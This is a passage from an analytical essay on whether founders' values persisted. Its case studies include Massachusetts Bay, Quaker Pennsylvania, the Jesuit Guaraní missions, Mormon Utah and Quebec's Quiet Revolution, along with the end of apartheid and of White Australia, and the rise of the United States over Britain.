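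Unlike the Virginia Company, Próspera has been able to take the state that gave it its powers to an outside tribunal, the World Bank's arbitration centre for investment disputes. It argues that the zones' own law guaranteed a transition of at least ten years and that investment treaties protect its rights for fifty years. Reports of the amount at stake range from about $1.6 billion in La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal* to about $10.7 billion in El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026). Honduras left the centre in August 2024, but this did not stop the cases already under way. La Prensa's *Conciliación, una opción para Honduras ante las demandas millonarias en el Ciadi* (2026) gave 16 August 2026 as the date of Honduras's return.

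Businesses in the zone are still operating without the legal regime that attracted them. Honduras can enforce its court's ruling on Roatán, whereas a state might be unable to enforce one against a private company in space. But a tribunal abroad may order Honduras to pay heavy compensation if it does. James I could end the Virginia Company's government through his own courts, and its investors had nowhere else to claim compensation.

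## Did colonies founded to preserve a religion preserve it?

Some colonies existed mainly to protect or spread a faith, whereas the directors of trading companies took little interest in what their settlers believed. The founders of the religious colonies used voting rights, land and schools to preserve their faith. Massachusetts Bay, Pennsylvania, the Jesuit missions in South America and Mormon Utah are the closest historical cases of people deliberately trying to make a society's values permanent.

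### Massachusetts Bay

The Puritans who founded Massachusetts thought the Church of England had kept too much of Catholicism. They wanted congregations of people who showed signs that God had saved them, and a government that protected what they considered true religion and punished error instead of tolerating other beliefs.

The Massachusetts Bay Company's charter became the colony's constitution. The company's leading members agreed at Cambridge, England, in August 1629 to emigrate if they could take the charter with them. In Boston, the company's general meeting became the colony's legislature, the General Court, and its voting members, called "freemen", became the electorate. In 1631 the Court ruled that only church members could become freemen.

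Limiting the vote to church members could not keep dissenters from voting if they were free to start their own church. A draft order of March 1636 among the Winthrop family's papers, the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Proposed Order of the General Court*, would have barred anyone from forming a church without the consent of the Court and the neighbouring churches. The colony's later legal code, excerpted in *The Laws and Liberties of Massachusetts Bay, part 2*, also required new churches to have the approval of magistrates and neighbouring elders. But the Court relaxed its standards when it wanted territory. It ignored the voting restriction when it absorbed towns in New Hampshire and Maine in the 1640s and 1650s, according to When and Where in Boston's *Right to vote is restricted in the Massachusetts Bay Colony*.

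The Court also controlled who could live in the colony. In 1637 it forbade towns to take in newcomers for more than three weeks without a magistrate's permission. That year it also banished Anne Hutchinson, who had accused most of the ministers of teaching that good conduct could earn salvation. Between 1659 and 1661 it hanged four Quakers who had come back after banishment. Neighboring Rhode Island took in many of the exiles, and the Court had no power over their beliefs there.

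The founders' children caused more trouble than the dissenters did. To become a full member, a person had to convince the congregation that he or she had been converted, and only members could have their children baptized. No law could produce a conversion, and many of the second generation, though baptized as infants and living respectably, never reported one. As a result, the founders' grandchildren were growing up outside the church. A meeting of ministers in 1657 and a synod in 1662 proposed a compromise, later called the Half-Way Covenant, that let baptized adults who had not converted have their children baptized but did not let them take communion or vote in church affairs. Some congregations split over the change. Historians have often treated it as a sign of religious decline, though people who refused to claim a conversion they hadn't felt may have been taking the doctrine very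 seriously.

Charles II then told the colony to stop using church membership as a test for voters, and in 1664 the Court agreed to let some men of property vote if a minister vouched for their orthodoxy. In 1684 an English court annulled the charter. The royal commission that followed, printed by the Colonial Society of Massachusetts, put a president and council over Massachusetts, New Hampshire, Maine and the Narragansett Country. The colonists overthrew the royal government in 1689, but under the new charter of 1691 the Crown appointed the governor, the right to vote depended on property, and all Christians except Catholics had freedom of worship.

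The Congregational churches kept one privilege much longer: towns taxed their residents to pay a minister, although Anglicans, Baptists and Quakers gradually won exemptions. Eventually the tax worked against the founders' doctrine, because by the early nineteenth century many taxpayers in the older towns were Unitarians, who rejected the Trinity. The founders of Dedham had signed a covenant to admit only people of like mind to the town. In 1818 its parish voters chose a Unitarian-leaning minister against the wishes of most church members, and the state's highest court let the parish keep the church's property. After orthodox Congregationalists lost dozens of churches in this way, many of them joined the dissenters in opposing the tax. Massachusetts ended it in 1833, the last state to do so. Dedham's first church is still open as a Unitarian Universalist congregation.

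Schooling outlasted the creed that inspired it. A Massachusetts law of 1647 required every town of fifty or more households to pay a teacher, on the grounds that Satan tried to keep people from reading Scripture. Harvard opened in the 1630s, largely to train ministers, but by 1805 its professor of divinity was a Unitarian. Town meetings also survived and, if Fischer is right, so did much of the Puritan regional culture.

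### Pennsylvania

Quakers believed that God speaks directly to each person, and they refused to swear oaths or fight. Charles II gave William Penn, a Quaker convert, the land for Pennsylvania in 1681 to settle a debt owed to Penn's father. Penn wanted Quakers to govern by their own principles and people of other faiths to live there freely, two aims that later came into conflict. His laws gave freedom of worship to everyone who believed in one God and reserved public office for Christians. The colony had no church tax and no compulsory militia, and Penn advertised for settlers in Germany.

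So many non-Quakers settled in Pennsylvania that by the 1750s Quakers were probably no more than a quarter of the population. Quakers still held 26 of the 36 seats in the Assembly in 1755. The oldest counties, where most Quakers lived, had more than their share of seats, and many German settlers voted for Quakers because they kept taxes low and did not conscript anyone.

This depended on peace with the Delaware, from whom Penn had bought land. In 1737 his sons, who had inherited the colony, used a dubious old deed to take more than a million acres in the Walking Purchase. Thomas Penn, the son who controlled most of the property, later joined the Church of England. In 1755, after the French and their allies defeated a British army in the west of the colony, Delaware warriors attacked frontier settlements, and settlers demanded protection.

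The Assembly voted money for defence, and some Quakers refused to pay the tax for it. In April 1756 the governor declared war on the Delaware and offered bounties for scalps. In London, opponents proposed to exclude Quakers from the Assembly by imposing an oath. English Quakers got the government to drop the idea by promising that Quakers in the colony would step aside for the duration of the war. Six members resigned that June and others did not stand again, which ended a Quaker majority that had lasted more than seventy years.

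The Quakers then tightened their rules. They expelled many members for marrying outsiders, and by the end of the 1770s they were also expelling slaveholders. They became a smaller group with less public power.

Penn wanted Pennsylvania to have both religious toleration and a Quaker government, but only toleration lasted. Once no denomination had a majority, each had a reason to defend religious freedom for all, even if its members cared nothing for Quaker ideas.

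The Amish, who came to Pennsylvania in the eighteenth century because of that toleration, have kept their founders' way of life much more closely than the Quakers. They never governed the colony. They number more than 400,000 in North America today, and by most estimates at least 85 per cent of their children join the church. At that rate, a couple with six children would see about five of them join, so the group can more than double in a generation without converts.

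### The Guaraní missions

The Jesuits, a Catholic order founded in 1534, were celibate, so they could not pass their faith on to children of their own. In South America they tried to establish it among the Guaraní, who farmed the forests where Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay now meet. They founded thirty missions, the first in 1609, which held more than 120,000 people at their peak (Valencia Caicedo 2017, *The Mission*). Each mission had only one or two priests, who largely kept Spanish colonists out and restricted trade. Children learned reading, writing and arithmetic in a school next to the church, and adults learned crafts such as masonry and embroidery in a workshop there.

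Missions offered the Guaraní some safety from Portuguese slave hunters, who had destroyed several early missions. Critics argue that the Jesuits took away the Guaraní's freedom, beat them and exposed them to epidemics.

European politics ended Jesuit control of the missions. Spain ceded seven of them to Portugal by treaty in 1750, and the Guaraní who resisted lost a war against both empires. Charles III expelled the Jesuits from Spain's territories in 1767, and by the end of 1768 none remained in the missions. They had ordained no Guaraní priests in more than 150 years, so nobody inside the missions could replace them. Royal administrators and other orders took over, and the population roughly halved by 1801. A French naturalist who visited the former mission of Loreto in 1827 nevertheless reported that people still followed its old customs.

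To test whether the missions still matter, Valencia Caicedo compared 578 municipalities in the five states where they had stood, by distance from the nearest mission, controlling for geography and weather. In the published version, *The Mission* (2019), he estimates that educational attainment today is 10 to 15 per cent higher in the former mission areas and that incomes are 10 per cent higher. In the 2017 version, being 100 kilometres closer to a mission was associated with 0.67 more years of schooling in Brazil, where the average was about five years.

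To check whether the Jesuits had chosen better land, Valencia Caicedo looked at missions they had founded but abandoned before 1659. He found no benefit today near those missions, or near the missions of the Franciscans, another Catholic order that converted the Guaraní but put less weight on schooling. This suggests that teaching made the difference, rather than Catholicism or the site. But neither group closely matches the lasting Jesuit missions, because the abandoned ones were exposed to slave hunters and the Franciscans had settled earlier and nearer to Asunción, the colonial capital.

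He also found larger gaps in literacy in the censuses of 1895, 1920 and 1950 than exist today. In Argentina and Brazil the gaps were concentrated among citizens rather than foreigners, as one would expect if families had passed on what the Jesuits taught. But German and Italian colonists settled much of southern Brazil in the nineteenth century, and their Brazilian-born children would have counted as citizens, so some of the gap there could reflect schooling the colonists brought with them. *When selection trumps persistence*, a study of missions at the Cape of Good Hope, warns that such research rarely deals properly with who chose to join or leave a mission.

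Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, which undermines many persistence studies and is an especially serious problem here. The missions lay so close together that a municipality's latitude and longitude account for 96 per cent of the variation in its distance from one, according to Conley and Kelly. When they replaced the real distances with random maps, the original method found a "significant" effect almost 60 per cent of the time. The chance of getting so strong a result if the missions had no effect was 2.4 per cent in the original calculation, 19 per cent once they allowed for broad geographical trends, and 51 per cent under their full method. The Jesuits' teaching is well documented and may have had lasting effects, but the figures of 10 and 15 per cent are very uncertain.

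Even if the estimates are right, they measure schooling and income, not faith. Most of the surrounding population also became Catholic, so the region's Catholicism today is not evidence that the missions worked. Valencia Caicedo (2018), in *Missionaries, human capital transmission, and economic persistence in South America*, reports surveys and experiments in which people in former mission areas behaved more generously and honestly than others nearby, but greater religiosity did not appear to explain the difference.

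### Utah

Joseph Smith founded the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whose members are often called Mormons, in New York State in 1830. After a mob killed him in Illinois in 1844, Brigham Young led many of his followers west. In 1847 they reached the valley of the Great Salt Lake, which then belonged to Mexico. They wanted a place where the church could gather and govern its converts. They also wanted to practise plural marriage, in which a man could have several wives. The church announced this doctrine publicly in 1852.

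The Mormon settlers in Utah were protected mainly by distance. Church leaders also distributed land and water, and a loan fund helped bring tens of thousands of converts from Europe. But the United States took the region from Mexico in 1848, less than a year after the settlers arrived. Brigham Young became the territory's first governor, and in 1857 the president sent troops to install a replacement. The railway arrived in 1869, and by 1890 Salt Lake City had enough outsiders to elect a mayor from the anti-church party.

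Congress had outlawed plural marriage in 1862 but did little to enforce the ban until the 1880s. An 1882 law barred polygamists from voting or holding office, and the courts sent more than a thousand men to prison. An 1887 law dissolved the Mormon church's corporation and let the government seize most of its property. The Supreme Court upheld the seizure in May 1890. That September the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, advised members not to enter any marriage that the law forbade. Utah became a state in 1896, with a constitution that banned plural marriage. Some church leaders quietly approved new plural marriages until 1904, when the church began to threaten offenders with expulsion.

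Latter-day Saints believe that their president can receive revelations, and Woodruff said that God had shown him what would happen if plural marriage continued. The church could therefore abandon its founder's teaching without admitting he had been wrong. The Puritans, who thought that revelation had ended with the Bible, had no one with comparable authority to change a rule. Some Latter-day Saints rejected the change, and small breakaway groups, whose members the church expels, still follow the founder's teaching on plural marriage.

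The church is still very powerful in Utah. *The Salt Lake Tribune* found in 2021 that nearly nine in ten state legislators belonged to it. The church counts about 2.2 million members in the state, just over 60 per cent of the population. Surveys find a lower share, because some people on the church's rolls no longer think of themselves as members. In the Pew Research Center's 2023–24 survey, about half of Utah's adults identified as Latter-day Saints, down from 55 per cent in 2014.

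The church works hard to pass on the faith, holding religious classes for teenagers next to public schools and sending young adults on missions of up to two years. Yet Pew found that only 54 per cent of Americans raised as Latter-day Saints still identified with the faith, down from 70 per cent in 2007. If that rate applied in Utah and nobody converted, a state made up entirely of members would be 54 per cent Latter-day Saint a generation later. Utah's rate may well be higher, since it is easier to stay in a church that most of one's neighbours attend.

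### Entry, children and outside powers

| Colony | Control of entry | Second generation | Outside power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Bay | Strict, with banishment and approval of new churches | Many never reported a conversion | England annulled the charter in 1684 |
| Pennsylvania | Almost none, by design | Most Quaker children kept the faith, but not all of Penn's | London's threat of an oath helped push Quakers from power in 1756 |
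| Guaraní missions | Strict, with most colonists kept out | Raised as Catholics, but never ordained | Spain expelled the Jesuits in 1767 |
| Utah | Distance and church control of land, until the railway | Strong for several generations, weaker now | Congress forced an end to plural marriage in 1890 |

In all four cases, a distant government overruled the founders, who had counted on its being far away or uninterested. They had between 43 years (Utah) and 158 years (the missions) before it did, and none of the four colonies could have stopped a government that had decided to act. Outside rule doesn't always weaken a founding religion, though. The Catholic Church in Quebec kept its hold for two centuries after the British conquest.

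Massachusetts is the most informative case because its system was in trouble before England intervened. The synod of 1662 met 22 years before the colony lost its charter, when many of the founders' children were failing to convert without any outside interference. Controlling who entered the colony could not solve this problem. The Unitarians who took over Dedham's church were mostly New Englanders by descent, not recent immigrants.

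The Quakers lost their majority in Pennsylvania because the colony admitted settlers of other faiths. But the Amish example suggests that a group can preserve its religion without controlling territory or government if its children stay. It still needs the government to leave it alone. In 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, which the Amish thought essential to keeping them in the community.

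The founders' arrangements lasted where their successors found them useful, as the trading companies' rules did. Unitarians could use schools that Puritans had founded, and Lutherans in Pennsylvania benefited from Penn's toleration as much as Quakers did. The rule that only church members could vote did not benefit anyone outside the churches, and most people in Massachusetts had no reason to restore it after it ended.

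## Why did Quebec and other settler societies break with their founding values?

Distant governments overruled the founders of all four religious colonies. Quebec's Catholic Church survived rule by a Protestant empire, then lost most of its public power in about ten years to a government that French-speaking Catholics had elected. South Africa and Australia also gave up racial orders that their settlers had treated as permanent. Nobody invaded any of the three, so they are useful cases for studying change from within.

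### The Church's province

Canada's 1867 constitution left education to the provinces. Quebec created a ministry for it in 1868 and abolished it in 1875 under pressure from the Church. Priests, brothers and nuns ran most of the French-speaking schools, hospitals and charities. By the early 1960s, more than 1,500 school boards each chose their own courses and textbooks. Only 13 per cent of French Canadian pupils finished the eleventh grade, compared with 36 per cent of English Canadians.

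Maurice Duplessis, premier from 1944 until his death in 1959, relied on rural voters and had the support of most of the rural clergy. His critics called those years the *Grande Noirceur*, or Great Darkness. Paul-Émile Léger, the archbishop of Montreal, remembered that the city knelt at seven every evening to say the rosary with him.

Much of the clerical power that collapsed in Quebec in the 1960s dated only from the nineteenth century. The French Crown had wanted a Catholic colony, and the first settlers brought the faith with them, but priests were scarce for decades after the British conquest. The Church rebuilt its strength only from about the 1840s, and it got rid of the education ministry in 1875, 267 years after Quebec City was founded.

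### The Quiet Revolution

The Liberals under Jean Lesage won the election of 22 June 1960 with 51.5 per cent of the vote, against 46.6 per cent for Duplessis's party, the Union Nationale. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Quiet Revolution* reports that the new government founded a public hospital network in 1961, lowered the voting age from 21 to 18, and ended married women's legal status as minors. It won a second election in 1962 on the issue of buying out the private electricity companies, and then bought them out. The provincial budget grew from $745 million in 1960–61 to $2.1 billion in 1966–67.

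A priest, Alphonse-Marie Parent, chaired the commission that Lesage appointed to study the schools. The commission recommended a department of education, and the government created one in 1964 over the Church's objections. The Church was in a poor position to refuse because, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Quiet Revolution (Plain-Language Summary)*, it could no longer afford to run the schools, which were filling with baby boomers.

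The Liberals lost the 1966 election to the Union Nationale, which won fewer votes yet more seats, mostly in rural areas that the reforms had barely touched. But the Union Nationale, Duplessis's old party, kept the department of education and continued the reforms, which left no major party willing to restore the old order.

### Empty pews and smaller families

Pinto, writing for the NATO Association of Canada, reports that 88 per cent of Quebec's Catholics told pollsters in 1957 that they went to Mass every week, and 85 per cent did in 1965. By 1970 weekly attendance in the province was 65 per cent, and The Christian Century now puts it at about 4 per cent. *Quebec's Bishops Hope Their Dwindling Church Will Rebound* (Christianity Today, 1984) gives the Church's own estimates, which started lower. The bishops told the Pope that regular attendance had fallen from 60 per cent in 1960 to 25 per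 cent.

Bibby and Archambault (2008), in *La religion à la carte au Québec*, used national surveys to compare generations. The table gives the share of Quebec's Catholics who went to church at least once a month.

| Year of birth | 1975 | 1990 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1946 | 59% | 58% | 53% |
| 1946–1965 | 31% | 23% | 12% |
| After 1965 | – | 23% | 16% |

They attribute the decline mainly to the baby boomers and those who came after them. This is right for the years since 1975, but nearly all the adults polled in 1965 belonged to the generation before the boomers. If 85 per cent of them went to Mass every week, and only 59 per cent went even monthly ten years later, many people who had grown up under the old order abandoned it as adults. If the bishops' figure of 60 per cent is closer to the truth, the older generation hardly changed, and the Church mostly lost their children,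 as the Puritans had in Massachusetts. The figures don't show which happened.

Fertility also fell steeply. Quebec's total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at that year's rates, was 4.09 in 1957, 3.86 in 1960 and 2.09 in 1970, according to the Institut de la statistique du Québec's *Total fertility rate and fertility rate by age group of mother, Quebec*. More than half of the decade's fall came between 1964 and 1967. The rate for Canada as a whole dropped from about 3.9 to 2.3 between 1960 and 1970, so most of Quebec's fall would probably have happened whichever church its people belonged to, even though it looks like open defiance of the Catholic ban on contraception.

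Over forty years, Quebecers stopped going to Mass but continued to call themselves Catholic. The census counted 88 per cent of them as Catholic in 1961 and 83 per cent in 2001. America (2022) reports that the Catholic share then fell from about 75 per cent to about 54 per cent in the decade to 2021, although immigration accounts for part of the drop.

### Why it happened so fast

The oldest explanation is the growth of industrial cities. City life weakened the influence of the parish, and by 1975 monthly church attendance was 37 per cent in Montreal, compared with 50 per cent elsewhere in the province. But Quebec had been mostly urban since about the 1920s, and polls showed high church attendance for another forty years.

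A new middle class explains the reforms better. In the 1940s and 1950s the social science faculties at Laval and Montreal trained specialists who found that the clergy ran the schools and hospitals, and English speakers ran the large companies. A bigger provincial state offered them careers in French. They had good reason to want the Church out of administration, but not necessarily to stop believing in God.

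Television reached Quebec in 1952 and gave Duplessis's critics an audience. René Lévesque, who later nationalized the electricity companies as a minister, first became famous as a television journalist. Television's effect on churchgoing is hard to isolate because the rest of North America was also watching it.

Michael Gauvreau, a historian of religion, found an important cause of Quebec's break inside the Church. In the 1930s the Church set up youth movements to win back young Catholics drawn to secular politics. Many members took up Personalism, a French Catholic philosophy of individual dignity and responsibility, and came to want a faith based on conviction instead of obedience. Then the Second Vatican Council of 1962–65, the worldwide meeting of bishops that modernized Catholic teaching, rejected the idea of a state religion. David Seljak, another historian of religion, argues that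 this helps explain why Quebec's bishops gave up their public role so quietly.

The state's takeover of schools and hospitals may have done the most to make leaving the Church easy, because a family could now quarrel with its priest without risking its relationship with the teacher or nurse. But it can't be the whole cause, since the number of priests and nuns was already falling after 1961, according to La Révolution tranquille's *The Decline of Religion*, and public schools kept a Catholic or Protestant label until 2000.

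Comparing Quebec's Catholics with those in the rest of Canada helps to separate these causes. Both groups had the same television, the same Second Vatican Council and similar cities, yet between 1975 and 2005 monthly church attendance fell from 51 to 24 per cent in Quebec and only from 62 to 53 per cent elsewhere. The main difference was that the Church in Quebec had been almost a second government. In a 1975 survey cited by Charron, 66 per cent of Quebecers blamed their disengagement on disappointment with the Church and a reaction against the religion imposed on them as children. The Church's power over schools was supposed to pass on the faith, but it seems to have turned many pupils against it.

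### A rupture, or the end of a long change?

Historians disagree about how suddenly Quebec changed. *French-Canadian Catholicism*, Behiels's review of Gauvreau's book, describes the main positions. Liberal writers blamed the Church for Quebec's backwardness and saw 1960 as a liberation. From the late 1970s, "revisionists" such as Paul-André Linteau, René Durocher and Jean-Claude Robert replied that industry and cities had been changing Quebec since soon after 1867, regardless of what its priests preached, and that the 1960s only completed the process. Gauvreau traced the first "quiet revolution" to the Catholic youth movements of the 1930s. He blamed the Church's later collapse on a small circle of radical Personalists around the sociologist Fernand Dumont, who used their Catholicism to support an independent, social-democratic Quebec. Behiels thinks this overstates the influence of a few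 intellectuals, because the Church's institutions were already in trouble by the 1950s.

Cardinal, Couture and Denis (1999), in *La Révolution tranquille à l’épreuve de la « nouvelle » historiographie*, questioned the idea that Quebec was a traditional society that became modern in 1960. They had good reason to, since Montreal had factories before Lesage took office. But the revisionists' evidence is mainly about work and where people lived. On their own account, the economy had been modern for decades while the Church still ran the schools. Public authority and religious practice changed abruptly, whereas the economy had changed gradually. Control of the schools changed hands in about four years, and weekly church attendance dropped by 20 points in five.

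Quebec also kept much from its founding. It still has French civil law, which Britain restored in 1774, although legislators have rewritten large parts of it. French speakers remained a large majority, and in 1977 the province made French the language of business. Traditional nationalists such as the priest and historian Lionel Groulx had warned that the language could not survive without the Church, but so far it has. Quebecers transferred their sense of nationhood from the Church to the provincial state, and *America* describes secularism as a key cultural value there. The language, some of the law and the place names survive from the 1660s, but the purpose that the founders thought they served does not.

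### Does Quebec refute Hartz?

Hartz published his theory in 1964, the year Quebec created its education department, and classed French Canada as a feudal fragment. Quebec's change alone does not refute him, because he expected foreign ideas to break into a fragment eventually. He compared the foreigner to a Martian in a horror story who "keeps coming closer all the time" (quoted in Meynell).

Some of Quebec's history fits this well. Personalism came from France and the Council's decisions from Rome. The panic that Hartz predicted has a parallel in the "Padlock Law", which Duplessis passed in 1937, during his first term. It let the government close any building used to spread communism, until Canada's Supreme Court struck it down in 1957. Hartz's theory also implies that a society with a feudal past should take to socialism more easily than the United States, and the Parti Québécois, which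 first won power in 1976, was social democratic.

Quebec had never been very isolated. It came under British rule in the 1760s, American investors owned many of its mines and mills, and some 900,000 French Canadians moved to the United States between 1840 and 1930, many of whom kept in touch with their relatives. The Church grew stronger during a century of this contact. By the 1960s, people inside Quebec's own institutions, including priests, had come to want what the outside world offered, and they had a government that could deliver it. Contact was probably necessary, but Hartz's theory doesn't explain why it changed Quebec in the 1960s and not in 1900.

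### South Africa: the excluded majority

Apartheid came later than the Dutch company's slave colony at the Cape, but it rested on the same distinction between masters and servants. The National Party, which introduced it, won the 1948 election, in which almost all voters were white, with fewer votes than its main opponent. The party's laws classified everyone by race, dictated where people could live and gave Black pupils inferior schooling. Black South Africans, the large majority, could own land in only about 13 per cent of the country.

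Black South Africans did the most to bring apartheid down. Workers in Durban struck illegally in 1973, and pupils in Soweto rose up in 1976 against lessons in Afrikaans. The government legalized Black trade unions in 1979, hoping to control them, but the unions became some of its strongest opponents. From 1984 an uprising made many townships ungovernable, and the government kept order only by emergency rule.

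Their leverage came partly from the economy. White farms and mines had depended on cheap migrant labour, but factories needed settled, skilled workers, and the laws kept such workers scarce. In 1985 the American bank Chase Manhattan refused to renew its loans to South Africa. Other banks followed, and the country had to freeze repayment of its foreign debt. The US Congress imposed trade sanctions the next year. Economists disagree about how much the sanctions cost, and some think the banks, which feared for their money, did more damage than governments did.

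White leaders then began to divide. Businessmen flew to Zambia in 1985 to meet the African National Congress (ANC), the banned liberation movement, and officials opened secret talks with its imprisoned leader, Nelson Mandela. In 1986 the largest Dutch Reformed church stopped using Scripture to defend apartheid. The collapse of communist governments in 1989 made the ANC, long an ally of Moscow, look less dangerous. President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC in February 1990, and 69 per cent of white voters backed negotiations in a 1992 referendum. The ANC won the first election open to all races in 1994.

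South Africa could break with its founding values without whites abandoning them. Many whites voted for a settlement because the alternatives looked worse. The people who took over had never shared the founders' beliefs, although their ancestors had lived in the country all along. Whites also kept much of their property, which the new constitution protected. A government audit in 2017 found that they still held 72 per cent of the farmland owned by individuals.

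### Australia: a policy nobody needed any more

In 1901, one of the Australian federation's first important laws kept out non-Europeans without mentioning race. Immigration officers could require a newcomer to write down fifty words in any European language, and they chose one the newcomer did not know. Nobody passed the test after 1909. The Labor Party and the unions supported the policy because they thought Asian workers would undercut wages, so the equality that Hartz traced to English radicals was restricted by race.

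Australian governments dismantled the White Australia policy slowly. They let some wartime refugees stay, abolished the dictation test in 1958 and, in 1966, admitted well-qualified non-Europeans and let them become citizens after five years instead of fifteen. Robert Menzies, prime minister since 1949, had rejected the 1966 changes when his immigration minister first proposed them, but his successor, Harold Holt, accepted them within weeks of taking office. Gough Whitlam's Labor government removed race from the rules in 1973.

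The people excluded by the policy had little power to change it, because most lived in other countries and could not vote or strike in Australia. Asian students who came on government scholarships in the 1950s made some Australians ashamed of the policy, and a group of Melbourne academics and church people campaigned against it. But officials and ministers made most of the decisions, with as little public debate as they could manage.

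Australian governments had several reasons to end the White Australia policy quickly. Newly independent Asian states resented it, and Australia wanted allies among them during the Cold War. Britain was trying to join the European Common Market, and Japan replaced it as Australia's largest export market in 1966–67. Mass immigration from southern and eastern Europe after 1945 had also shown that newcomers who spoke no English need not lower wages. By the 2021 census, India and China were the most common foreign birthplaces after England. Australia kept the power to choose its immigrants and now selects many of them by skill.

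### Which conditions would a closed world lack?

In Quebec, South Africa and Australia, the old order had begun to harm the people who ran it. The Church could not pay for its schools, white South Africans could not borrow abroad, and Australian ministers were offending the countries they traded with. Some of those in charge then changed sides, and existing political institutions carried out the change. Quebec's reformers won an ordinary election, a white parliament voted to end white rule, and an Australian cabinet altered its regulations. A constitution that no legislature could amend would have made each break harder.

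Much of the pressure to abandon founding values came from outsiders, who also offered alternatives. A society with no rivals would have no foreign creditors or offended customers, and its people would have no neighbours to compare themselves with. Without outsiders, Australia would probably have changed least, because hardly anyone inside the country could have forced it to change.

South Africa's break depended less on foreigners. Even without sanctions, strikers and township residents could have made apartheid costly, though perhaps not by 1990. They had this power because white-owned industry needed them. A ruling group that didn't need the labour of the people it excluded, and could police them cheaply, would have had much less reason to negotiate.

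Quebec's break is the hardest for a founder to guard against. Its ideas came partly from France and Rome, but the people who stopped going to Mass were lifelong Catholics and their children. A generation can reject what its teachers insist on without any foreign help. Even without outsiders, founders could prevent a break like this only if their successors did not change their minds.

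## How did one settler society become a dominant power, and did its values spread with it?

Outsiders could pressure Quebec, South Africa and Australia partly because all three were small. The United States outgrew the country that founded it and became the world's largest economy, so it is the best historical test of whether founders' values spread when their settlement becomes the strongest country.

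### How the United States outgrew Britain

The first American census, in 1790, counted 3.9 million people but left out most Native Americans. Great Britain, meaning England, Wales and Scotland, then had about 10 million.

| | 1790 | 1900 | 1950 | Yearly growth, 1790–1900 | Yearly growth, 1900–1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.9 million | 76 million | 151 million | 2.7% | 1.4% |
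| Great Britain | about 10 million | 37 million | 49 million | 1.2% | 0.6% |

From 1790 to 1900, the American population grew 1.5 percentage points a year faster than Britain's, and so went from two-fifths of Britain's size to twice its size. At Britain's rate, the United States would have had about 15 million people in 1900. In 1751 Benjamin Franklin supposed that the colonists would double every 25 years, or grow about 2.8 per cent a year, and predicted that within a century most Englishmen would live on the American side of the Atlantic. By 1850 the United States had 23 million people and England about 17 million, although many of the Americans had no English ancestors.

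Most of the early growth came from births. The population grew by 3 per cent a year between 1790 and 1830, when few immigrants arrived. American women had about seven children each around 1800, compared with five or six in England. As on the Quebec frontier, couples who could get land could marry young. The enslaved population grew from 0.7 million in 1790 to 4 million in 1860, also mainly through births, since Congress banned the import of captives from 1808. Immigration mattered more later, and about 19 million people arrived between 1820 and 1900. The demographer Campbell Gibson attributed about half of the 1990 population to people who were in the country in 1790 and half to later immigrants.

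The United States could give so many young couples a farm only because it could take land from weaker Indigenous nations. The historian Claudio Saunt estimates that it took about 1.5 billion acres from them between 1776 and 1887. In the 1830s it drove the Cherokee and other nations out of the Southeast, and thousands died on the way. The 1900 census counted only about 237,000 Native Americans.

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that the United States produced 1.8 per cent of the world's output in 1820, 19 per cent in 1913 and 27 per cent in 1950. Britain's share was 5 per cent in 1820 and 6.5 per cent in 1950. Between 1820 and 1950 the American population grew about fifteenfold and income per person between seven- and eightfold, so population growth contributed more to the increase in American output than rising income per person did.

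Britain's other settler colonies grew quickly in the same period. The historian James Belich, in *Replenishing the Earth* (2009), treats the American West and the "British West" of Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa as parts of one settler revolution. The number of English-speakers grew from 12 million in 1780 to 200 million in 1930, or about 1.9 per cent a year. Belich attributes much of this growth to "mass transfer", the new ability to move people, goods, money and information across oceans and mountains in bulk, and denies that it came from a superior race, culture or set of institutions. In his account, settlement came in booms, when a district's population could double in ten years while people borrowed money to build farms, towns and railways. A crash usually followed, and the district recovered by exporting food or raw materials to London or New York.

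Chicago was a village in the early 1830s and had more than a million people in 1890. Melbourne, which settlers founded in 1835, had nearly half a million by 1891 under the British Crown, so the American constitution cannot explain the boom. Both cities had the English language, English law and access to British lenders, so a shared culture could still be the cause. But Russians in Siberia, Chinese migrants in Manchuria, and Italians and Spaniards in Argentina had comparable settlement rushes. The timing of settlement seems to have mattered more than the founders' beliefs.

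### Why most fragments never became dominant

Colonies had outgrown their parents before. Settlers from Tyre, in modern Lebanon, founded Carthage in what is now Tunisia, in 814 BC by the traditional date. As Assyria and then Babylon weakened Tyre, Carthage became the leading Phoenician city in the western Mediterranean. It kept sending offerings to the temple of Melqart, Tyre's chief god, and had envoys in Tyre when Alexander the Great besieged it in 332 BC. But from the fifth century BC, Carthage's inscriptions gave first place to the goddess Tanit, who had been a minor figure in Tyre.

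Carthage failed to outgrow Rome, which was better at absorbing other peoples. The Greek historian Polybius estimated that Rome could call on more than 700,000 men in 225 BC, because it had made the peoples of Italy its citizens or allies. Carthage relied heavily on mercenaries and on Libyan subjects, many of whom had rebelled in 241 BC. Rome destroyed the city in 146 BC. People in the countryside still spoke Carthage's language more than 500 years later, though nobody governed as its founders had.

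Brazil outgrew Portugal without becoming a great power. Each had roughly 3 million people in 1800, but by 1950 Brazil had 52 million and Portugal 8 million. When Napoleon's army invaded Portugal in 1807, the royal court fled to Rio de Janeiro and governed the empire from there until 1821. Yet by Maddison's estimates Brazil produced less than 2 per cent of the world's output in 1950. Its income per person was about half that of the United States in 1820 and about a sixth in 1950. Slavery lasted until 1888, and in the 1872 census fewer than one person in five could read. Portugal was also much easier to outgrow than Britain, which was the leading industrial country for much of the nineteenth century.

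Canada and Australia were rich and took part in the same boom as the United States, but they had far less good farmland. In 1950 Canada had about 14 million people and Australia 8 million. Spanish America had plenty of land and people, but it broke up into more than a dozen republics after independence. The United States could easily have divided too, and stayed together only through a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. The United States had fertile land, a rich trading partner, weak neighbours and a single government during the century when railways and steamships made rapid settlement possible. Most other fragments lacked at least one of these.

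### The constitution as a model

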